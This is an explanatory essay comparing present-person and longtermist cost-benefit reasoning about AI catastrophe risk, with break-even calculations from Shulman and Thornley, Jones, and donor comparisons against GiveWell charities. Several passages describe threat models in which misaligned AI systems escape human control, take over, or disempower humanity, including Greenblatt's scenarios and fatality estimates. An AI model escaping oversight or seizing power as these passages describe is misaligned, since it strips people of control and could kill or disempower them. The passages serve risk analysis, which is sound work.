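# Low Probabilities of AI Catastrophe: When Concern for People Alive Today and Concern for the Long Future Recommend Different Priorities

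## Why would the probability of catastrophe decide whether the two views agree?

AI safety combines technical research and public policy to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of this work addresses the risk that AI systems might escape human control or be used as weapons, and kill a large part of humanity or permanently take power away from human beings. Estimates of how likely this is differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and people disagree just as widely about how much governments and donors should spend to prevent it.

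Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* discusses two reasons that supporters give for heavy spending on prevention. The first is that a catastrophe could kill billions of people. The second is that it could also end the species or permanently wreck civilization, so an enormous number of people who might have lived good lives would never exist.

On the present-person view, only harms and benefits to people alive now matter. It belongs to a family of views that philosophers call person-affecting, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, describe as being about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines when to develop AI far beyond human ability from a person-affecting stance.

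Longtermists hold that effects on the long-run future, including effects on people not yet born, matter greatly or most in deciding what we should do now. They also care about people alive today, so their case for an investment includes the present-person case, which counts the benefits to those people, plus the longtermist residual, which counts the remaining benefits. If the present-person case is strong enough to justify the spending by itself, the two camps can fund the same work without settling their philosophical disagreement.

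### Expected value, and two ways to describe a smaller risk

Both camps usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people likewise saves 10 lives in expectation.

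Suppose a safety project cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk was 10%, it falls by one percentage point to 9%, which saves 80 million lives in expectation among 8 billion people. If the risk was 0.1%, it falls by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000. The relative reduction is the same, but the project saves a hundred times as many lives in the first case because the risk falls by a hundred times as many percentage points.

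Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that would save 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. The expected number is lower if we account for people who would die of something else before the asteroid hit.

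### The claim that the two views agree

In 2022 two writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, argued that its members should stop starting with the long future when they talk to newcomers. Neel Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, argued that most of the movement's practical conclusions need only the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime and that biological threats, especially engineered pathogens, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so.

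Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, worked full-time on AI safety while being sceptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He thought those moral disagreements had basically no important implications for his own actions. His own estimate of the AI risk was 10–20%, so the 1% was a deliberately low bar. He did not derive either figure from a comparison of costs. In support, he pointed out that people want bridges and planes to have safety records far better than 0.1%. That is a good reason to spend something on a 1% risk of extinction, but it does little to show how much. Nanda also conceded that the moral claims he was setting aside may matter much more for a reader who rejects the figures.

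*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a more recent post, uses the same threshold. It argues that even a 1% chance that humanity will develop, within a decade, a technology it might not survive is a credible near-term risk. It concludes only that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that longtermism does lead to different conclusions from thoughtful concern for the short term, but rarely, and in ways that seldom affect practice. He argued that AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill most of the post's readers within their lifetimes. He made exceptions for projects with slow, compounding effects, such as raising economic growth by a hundredth of a percent a year or gradually shifting a civilization's values, but he rarely saw longtermists working on these unless the projects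 also had nearer-term effects.

Alexander invented a case in which the two views diverge. Suppose one could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill the entire population of 10 billion, and suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million deaths averted, so someone concerned only with the short term is indifferent between them, while a longtermist much prefers to prevent the war. Alexander thought such choices almost never arise, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

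Alexander's other calculation is more useful because it compares what the same money could achieve under each view. At the population he used, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives. The charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell could save that many for about $30 million, or roughly $4,300 a life. Alexander expected $30 million of work on existential risk to reduce the risk by much more than one millionth. The agreement between the two views therefore depends on an empirical premise about how much risk reduction money can buy, and that premise is much easier to satisfy when there is a lot of risk to remove.

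### The ceiling on what present people can gain

About 8 billion people are alive, so preventing an otherwise certain extinction would save 8 billion present lives, the most any event can threaten. The table shows what entirely removing a risk of extinction would be worth at different levels of risk. The third column values present lives at Alexander's $4,300 each, and the fourth uses a figure of 100 trillion expected future people from Greaves and colleagues.

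| Risk removed | Present lives saved, in expectation | Cost of saving as many through charity | Future lives made possible, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $3.4 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1% | 80 million | $340 billion | 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $34 billion | 100 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $3.4 billion | 10 billion |

Every column shrinks in proportion to the probability, but the longtermist column starts from a much larger number. At a risk of 0.01%, a donor who cares only about present people should pay at most $3.4 billion to eliminate the risk entirely, and real programmes eliminate only a small fraction of it. In the same row, the longtermist count of lives is still larger than the world's population.

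The longtermist figure also has no natural maximum. Greaves and colleagues reach 100 trillion by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with 10 billion people living in each century. They leave out the settlement of other solar systems, which would raise the total enormously. When lives are counted this way, the asteroid system saves one for $400 instead of $5 million. All this depends on accepting that it is a loss when possible people never live, which someone with the present-person view denies.

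William MacAskill, one of the philosophers behind that estimate, replied beneath Alexander's post that even if the two camps agree on what is best to do, this is "a very fragile state of affairs", because the evidence could change or new money could use up the best opportunities. One of his examples was a slowdown in AI progress that made the near-term risk look smaller. People recruited by the fear of imminent death would then have no particular reason to move on to the next-best longtermist project. Another commenter estimated roughly that the short-term urgency requires a risk on the order of one percent or tens of percent, whereas a longtermist would still rank the problem at or near the top if the chance over thirty years were one in a thousand. Eli Lifland discussed the same doubt in a reply that August.

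### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Forecasters who estimate "the risk from AI" may have different events in mind, and the two views weigh those events differently. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord uses a broader category, "existential catastrophe", which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It includes permanent disempowerment, in which AI systems or their successors control the future while some or all people go on living.

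That last category is hard to forecast. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues first tried to stay close to Ord's wording, but could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity's potential had been destroyed. They settled on extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI, because systems that seized power might run a booming economy and keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything without a massacre.

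A survey can also combine different outcomes in a single probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI specialists for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A longtermist can use such a figure largely as it is, because either outcome would mean losing most of the future. Someone concerned with people alive today needs to know how many of them would die, which the combined figure doesn't show.

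In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives what he calls a low-effort and very speculative estimate of how many people would die. If misaligned AI systems (systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions) take over, he expects about half of living people to die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Such systems would need very few resources to keep humans alive, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. One reader replied that the chance of their caring even a little was no more than 10–15%, which would make the expected death toll much higher. On Greenblatt's numbers, a 10% risk of takeover means 400 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million if a takeover killed everyone. Survivors would suffer too, and the present-person view should count their losses, though there is no agreed way to value them.

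Not all longtermists regard a takeover as the loss of the future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that AI systems replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but a short-term one, without the astronomical loss that longtermists fear. If that is right, the longtermist residual in the case against takeover is much smaller than the table suggests.

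The definitions can also lead to understating the present-person case, which happens when it is tested against extinction forecasts alone. A disaster that kills most people but spares the species is nearly as bad as extinction for those alive today, and Nanda said that he cared less about the distinction than a longtermist would. The sceptical forecasters studied by Rosenberg and colleagues gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 but 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. At today's population, the 1% figure implies at least 48 million expected deaths, while the 0.12% figure implies fewer than 10 million.

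### Two meanings of "justified"

A government usually asks whether a programme is worth its cost. Officials put a money value on preventing one expected death, called the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. Shulman and Thornley apply this standard. A donor trying to do the most good applies a harder one, because the programme must beat the best other use of the same money. For Alexander, that meant beating a charity that saves a life for about $4,300.

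A programme can easily pass the government's test but fail the donor's. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001 percentage points. Counting future people, a £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same donation to the best short-term charities would save about 4. If only people alive today count, the donation to AI safety saves 0.8 of a life, even assuming the catastrophe would have killed everyone. That is £12,500 per life, which is very cheap by the standards of public policy, but a donor with the present-person view would save five times as many people by giving to the charities.

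Each test therefore has its own break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe below which the investment no longer pays for itself by that standard. Let C be the cost of a programme, r the share of the risk it removes, N the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and V the most one is willing to pay to save a life. The programme breaks even when the probability equals

C ÷ (r × N × V).

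Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk of an event that would kill all 8 billion people. If V is $10 million, the programme breaks even when the probability of the event is about 0.001%, or one in 80,000. A government that counted only its own citizens would use a smaller N, so its threshold would be higher. If V is $4,300, the break-even probability is about 2.9%. A donor who used that V but also counted the 100 trillion future people would break even at about one in 430,000.

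Nanda's 1% falls between the first two thresholds. At that risk, this imaginary programme is sound public policy and a longtermist donor should fund it, but a donor who cares only about people alive today should give to the charity instead. If the same reduction cost $1 billion, the present-person donor's threshold would drop to 0.29%, and the programme would be worth funding by all three standards.

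## How low can the risk fall before a government should stop spending heavily?

Shulman and Thornley, like the economist Charles Jones, use the value of a statistical life to judge how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. All three conclude that the United States should spend far more, even if future generations are given no weight. Both calculations start from a risk of roughly 1% or 2% over the next decade. Reworking them shows how far the risk could fall before the conclusion no longer held.

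### The value of a statistical life

According to US Coast Guard guidance, a value of $13.2 million reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, such as $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, not the worth of a specific person. If 100,000 people each pay $132 to remove that risk, they pay $13.2 million in total and prevent one death on average.

Economists find these amounts by asking people directly or by observing their choices, such as how much they pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European ones tend to use surveys. The risks in these studies are often around 1 in 10,000 per year.

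The value rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and uses $14.2 million for 2025, so the round figure of $10 million is now somewhat low for the United States.

Officials don't always apply the test. Under the Coast Guard guidance, measured costs and benefits should not alone determine whether a regulation is justified. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency was ending its long-standing practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. The calculations below describe what a government should do if it applies the test, not what it will do.

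### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost about $320 billion over a decade, and allow for $400 billion. Nearly all of the money would go towards measures against pandemics, including $176 billion for the biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget and $122 billion for a network that monitors water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion.

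They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the package to cut the risk of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

1. The world's population will stay below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
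2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Suppose the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year roughly halves the benefit, to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share is worth $517 billion.

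The package is therefore worth more than its cost on the present-person view, even when the government ignores everyone outside the United States. Most of the inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit to Americans, including those not yet born, is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

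The weakest input is the assumption that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" asks the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds, varied to reflect everything we are unsure about, and claims that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The paper calls this a low bar, and it is if the risk is as high as the paper estimates. It combines estimates by Toby Ord into a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, so the package has to remove only about one-eighteenth of the risk. If the risk over the decade were 0.1%, the package would have to remove all of it.

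On the paper's cautious figures, the $400 billion package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or by 0.077 points if only Americans now alive count. If the total risk is smaller than that, the benefits can't cover the cost, even if the package eliminates the risk entirely.

Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for the pandemic measures. Pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 occur about once a century, and one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so preventing a fifth of such pandemics would be worth about $32 billion a year. That is enough to cover the cost of the pandemic measures without relying on any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. The AI measures can't be justified in the same way, because there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

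### The break-even for the AI work alone

The AI part is also much cheaper. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme pays for itself by cutting the risk by just under 0.0016 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The break-even cut is 0.0019 percentage points when only living Americans count. It falls to about 0.0006 when future Americans are included again and the calculation uses the higher value of life and the lower discount rate.

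The lowest risk that would justify the spending depends on what fraction of the risk the programme would remove, which nobody has measured. Counting only living Americans, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would break even if the risk over the decade were about 0.02%. One that removed a hundredth would break even at about 0.2%, and one that removed a thousandth at nearly 2%.

A modest AI safety budget can therefore be justified even when the risk is very low, provided the work is reasonably effective. But $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, or about 0.003% of American GDP, so justifying heavy spending requires an argument about much larger sums.

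### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he asks what a similar response would cost.

In his model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction, x. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. The person chooses x to maximise

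u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. The baseline V excludes the value of future generations, although Jones also tries a version that includes it.

The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

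The risk with no spending is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls toward that limit as spending rises. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and even an infinite budget would leave a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy:

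u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones first uses numbers he regards as low, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

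The full model assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would halve the removable part, cutting the total risk to 0.75%. The value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. If the risk is 1% but only a fifth of it is removable, optimal spending falls to 5.9%.

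Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the number of years before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

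Growiec and Prettner (2025) study a similar trade-off between growth and extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In a summary of the paper, they write that even low-probability catastrophes justify large investments in safety, and that in some cases a rational person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

### Where Jones's optimum reaches zero

The average of 8.1% is no guide for a government that believes the risk is 0.1%, because the risk in Jones's simulations averages 1%. His rule for when to spend nothing is more useful. The best budget is zero when

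ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP is the most that people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 1% × ½ × 120, or 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Because WTP is proportional to the risk, the left side falls to 1 when the risk falls to a third of its baseline level, and optimal spending in the model is then zero. The break-even probability is therefore about 0.33%.

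The rule is an approximation that slightly understates the effect of the first dollars spent. Replacing ξ with the exact term, −ln(1 − ξ), changes 0.5 to 0.69 and lowers the break-even risk to 0.24%. Jones notes that at a risk of 0.1% the best investment would be zero. The table applies both versions of the rule to other assumptions, with the period kept at ten years.

| Assumptions | Break-even, approximate | Break-even, exact |
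|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33% | 0.24% |
| 80% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 0.21% | 0.15% |
| A life is worth $5 million, instead of $10 million | 0.67% | 0.47% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 0.83% | 0.59% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 0.83% | 0.73% |
| Both of the last two | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Above the break-even, the recommended budget rises steeply, reaching about 2.7% of GDP at a risk of 0.3% with the other baseline values unchanged. Fewer than 12% of Jones's simulations draw a risk below 0.24%, so most of the simulations with a recommended budget of zero must be ones in which the risk is higher but spending does too little to reduce it.

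### Does the model charge for all ten years?

A problem with units in Jones's figures affects the break-even more than anything in the table. He values eliminating all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth 0.4 of a year's GDP. People would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

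The model appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. If people pay for all ten years, every break-even in the table becomes ten times as high. The baseline figure rises to 2.4%, or 3.3% by the approximate rule, and at Jones's own 1% risk the best budget is zero.

A simpler calculation gives the same answer. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person, and in the baseline, spending that much lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first and most productive dollars return only about 42 cents each after adjusting for age and discounting.

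Jones's August 2025 slides describe x as a "one-time investment", which suggests a way to keep the result. Spending 15.8% of a single year's GDP would cost less than the resulting safety is worth. But the model gives that answer only if a tenth of a year's GDP reduces the risk as much as Jones says a whole year's GDP does. The break-even is therefore 0.24% if cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% would take about $3 trillion, and 2.4% if it would take $31 trillion.

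A result from information security supports this reading. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). For the curve that Jones uses, the same ceiling applies to the part of the loss that spending can remove. In the baseline, that part is 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the ceiling is about 22% of a year's GDP. A single payment of 15.8% is below the ceiling, but ten such payments are far above it.

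The two calculations use very different rates for how much risk a given sum removes. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. At the rate in Jones's stated baseline, the same sum would cut it by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much. Shulman and Thornley's package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, which may explain part of the gap, but neither rate comes from a measurement.

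Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, points out that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, whereas it is less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. Most of the proposed measures would also affect how AI develops, so their cost is hard to separate from the benefits of AI that people would give up.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator making an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research. The extra research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. The underlying hazard roughly halves in both cases, because in the model safety knowledge scales down every later danger. If that also held at a risk of 0.1%, the risk would fall to about 0.05%. Gan describes the results as a conditional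 scenario built from judgments about the risk, so they are not evidence that safety research works this way.

### What the first dollar buys

Even with the units settled, the sharp cut-off comes from the shape of the curve Jones chose. On that curve, the first dollar spent has a limited return, proportional to the risk. Once the risk is low enough, the first dollar returns less than it costs and later dollars return even less, so the best budget is exactly zero.

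In practice, a government choosing among hundreds of projects would probably start with the few that are cheap and unusually promising, and those could be worth funding at risks too low to justify the average project. Shulman and Thornley think there are many such projects, since by their count the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They also expect returns to fall quickly, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In one of their examples, two measures against engineered pathogens would each cut a 1% risk to 0.5% if used alone, but the second one adopted would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

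A logarithmic curve captures both features. Suppose that each doubling of the budget removes another 1% of the original risk. The second $100 million then achieves as much as the next $200 million and the $400 million after that. One more dollar always achieves less than the last, but the return on a small budget can be very high. The best budget on such a curve is

0.0144 × risk × value of the lives at stake,

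where 0.0144 is the 1% divided by the natural logarithm of 2. If 330 million American lives are worth $10 million each, the lives at stake are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Ignoring discounting, the best total budget is about $480 billion when the risk is 1%, $48 billion at 0.1%, $4.8 billion at 0.01% and $480 million at 0.001%. The formula needs a small existing programme to start from, because a budget of zero has no doublings. Starting from $100 million, a budget of $48 billion takes about nine doublings and removes 9% of the risk.

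On the logarithmic curve, the recommended budget falls steadily as the risk falls and never drops suddenly to zero. At a risk of 0.1%, it is $48 billion, compared with nothing on Jones's curve. Nobody knows which curve is more accurate, but the logarithmic one better matches how research is usually funded, with small teams that have good ideas coming first and expensive, less certain projects later.

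The logarithmic curve, however, gives little support to spending on the scale that Jones recommends. Even a 1% risk justifies only $480 billion over ten years, or about 0.15% of GDP a year. Spending whole percentage points of GDP would be justified only if the risk were well above 1% or safety programmes worked much better than this example assumes. A programme costing a few billion dollars in total can still be worth its cost at a risk of 0.01%.

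### Can the same value apply to the death of everyone?

All of these calculations take a value measured on small risks to individuals and multiply it by the number of people who might die. The size of the risk causes little difficulty when probabilities are low. A programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09% reduces each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, which is the size of risk that the studies measure. Removing a 1% risk is a reduction a hundred times larger. At $10 million a life, it would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. People cannot keep paying in proportion to the risk removed as the amount approaches their whole income. Jones allows for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

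Extinction may also differ from the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of losing each person, and Lashkari also questions this assumption. It is a natural starting point on the present-person view, but wage studies leave out some of the harm. Someone who takes a dangerous job expects their children and their life's work to survive them, and extinction would destroy those too. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Shulman and Thornley argue for placing a higher value on preventing deaths in some catastrophes. They point out that British and American officials have recommended a higher value for cancer, which is usually a worse way to die than an accident, and they think nuclear winter and engineered pandemics are worse ways to die too.

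Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments have spent to guard against a large asteroid impact, which would threaten everyone. By a rough estimate, about $3 billion of American spending on planetary defence reduced the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves around 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each. Jones uses $7.5 million, ten times as much, for a life ten years from now. If $0.75 million were the right value, every break-even in Jones's model would be ten times higher.

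The value estimated from asteroid spending probably isn't the right one. The estimate assumes that each dollar bought the same amount of safety, and Chevalier accepts that other assumptions would raise it. Low spending on asteroids is also better evidence of how governments behave than of how much people value their lives. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The public may support more protection without being able to judge whether officials are spending enough, and judging this would be even harder with AI, where experts disagree about the risk itself.

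Lashkari also asks whether a government should use a single probability when the evidence is so thin. A cautious alternative is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable probabilities in a plausible range. This rule favours spending more when the doubt is about how large the danger is, but it can favour spending less when the doubt is about whether safety programmes work. It therefore does not reliably support a programme whose effects are as uncertain as the risk.

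Finally, a government may count only a small share of the lives it protects. Safety research funded by one country reduces the risk for every other, and Chevalier warns that this tempts each country to let others pay. For a country of 5 million people that values a life as highly as the United States does, the $10 billion AI programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worth funding, 66 times the cut the United States would need. Shulman and Thornley suggest sharing the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries.

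## At what probability does AI safety stop being the best use of a donor's money?

AI safety has to pass a harder test for a donor than for a government, because some charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. One reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a post about Jones's paper, puts the cost at about $5,000. Jones values a life at 2,000 times that amount.

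### What a donor could buy instead

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average cost per life saved for four programmes, based on grants from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine for children, $4,500 for cash incentives for vaccination in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that a more recent grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

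An extra donation may not save lives that cheaply, because another funder might have paid for the best grants anyway. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If large funders cover the best opportunities, a new donor's money in effect pays for the weakest grant that still qualifies.

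GiveWell's benchmark for grants is the good done by giving cash to very poor people. It rated the Congo grant at 16 times the benchmark, but its minimum is now 6 times (GiveWell 2026). A grant at that minimum, with the same mix of benefits, would avert a death for about $11,000. Coefficient Giving's minimum for health work is one year of healthy life per $100, or about $6,000 for a child who gains 60 years. The calculations below use $4,100 for a strong current grant and $11,000 for a marginal one.

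GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally, but the uncertainty has some limits. For the Congo grant, the middle half of GiveWell's range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, a factor of about four. Global health can also absorb a lot of money. GiveWell's *All Categories Blogs* (2026) gives a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032.

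### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, was suspicious of the claim that people should choose the same priority whether or not they care about future generations. In August 2022 he roughly compared what different causes could achieve, counting only present lives.

| Cause | Main inputs | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people | $375 |
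| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 (human-life equivalent) |
| Engineered pathogens | About $2.4 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk to 8 billion people | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk to 5 billion people | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

Lifland based the AI figure on an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Several years earlier, it had estimated that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland guessed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. He also guessed that "1%" meant one hundredth of the risk, and used Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the risk. If 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost would have been $37.50 per life.

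For pathogens, Lifland began with an academic estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Combined with Ord's 3% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, that gives about $104,000 per life saved. The estimate was meant to be conservative, so Lifland thought the true cost might be 10 or 100 times lower. He divided by 100, partly because the same work would prevent deaths in smaller pandemics. Without that adjustment, fighting pathogens would look much worse than buying mosquito nets.

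Lifland had no estimate of what money could do about nuclear war, so he adapted one from pathogens. But he used $25 billion for each 1% of the risk, about ten times the $2.4 billion that his pathogen figure implies. Using $2.4 billion in both rows would make preventing nuclear war the cheapest option in the table, at $120 per life. On the other hand, the estimate makes prevention look too cheap by combining a 40% chance of any nuclear war this century with 5 billion deaths, the average toll of a full-scale one. The order of these rows is therefore a poor guide to where a donor should give.

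The animal welfare figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a human's. Lifland used an estimate based on neuron counts, which give chickens very little weight, and some readers thought the true advantage over global health could be hundreds of times larger. The present-person view covers only people, so this row doesn't count under it. Even a donor who cared about all animals alive today would find the figure hard to use, since most of the hens that benefit from a campaign against cages have not yet hatched.

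On Lifland's figures, AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as global health. He did not consider this a clear win, because he thought many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that making existential risk a strong priority may require caring about future people. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds both kinds of work through Coefficient Giving, was less convinced of this, since an advantage of 4 to 20 times is still large. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker there, agreed that Moskovitz's point would follow from Lifland's numbers. But he thought that, given the projects available to fund, money could reduce AI risk substantially less than 80,000 Hours had estimated.

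### The break-even for a donor

Lifland's AI calculation rearranges the earlier break-even formula to give the cost of saving a life when the probability of catastrophe is p:

cost per life = C ÷ (N × p × r).

If C is $3 billion, N is 8 billion people and r, the share of the risk removed, is 1%, the cost per life is $37.50 ÷ p. That comes to $375 if the risk, p, is 10%, $3,750 if it is 1% and $37,500 if it is 0.1%.

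The cost per life saved through AI safety equals Lifland's $4,500 for global health when the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.83%, or 1 in 120. Below that risk, a donor who counts only present people should choose global health. The break-even risk is 0.91% when the alternative is the recent Congo grant, at $4,100 per life, and 0.34% when it is a marginal global health grant, at $11,000 per life.

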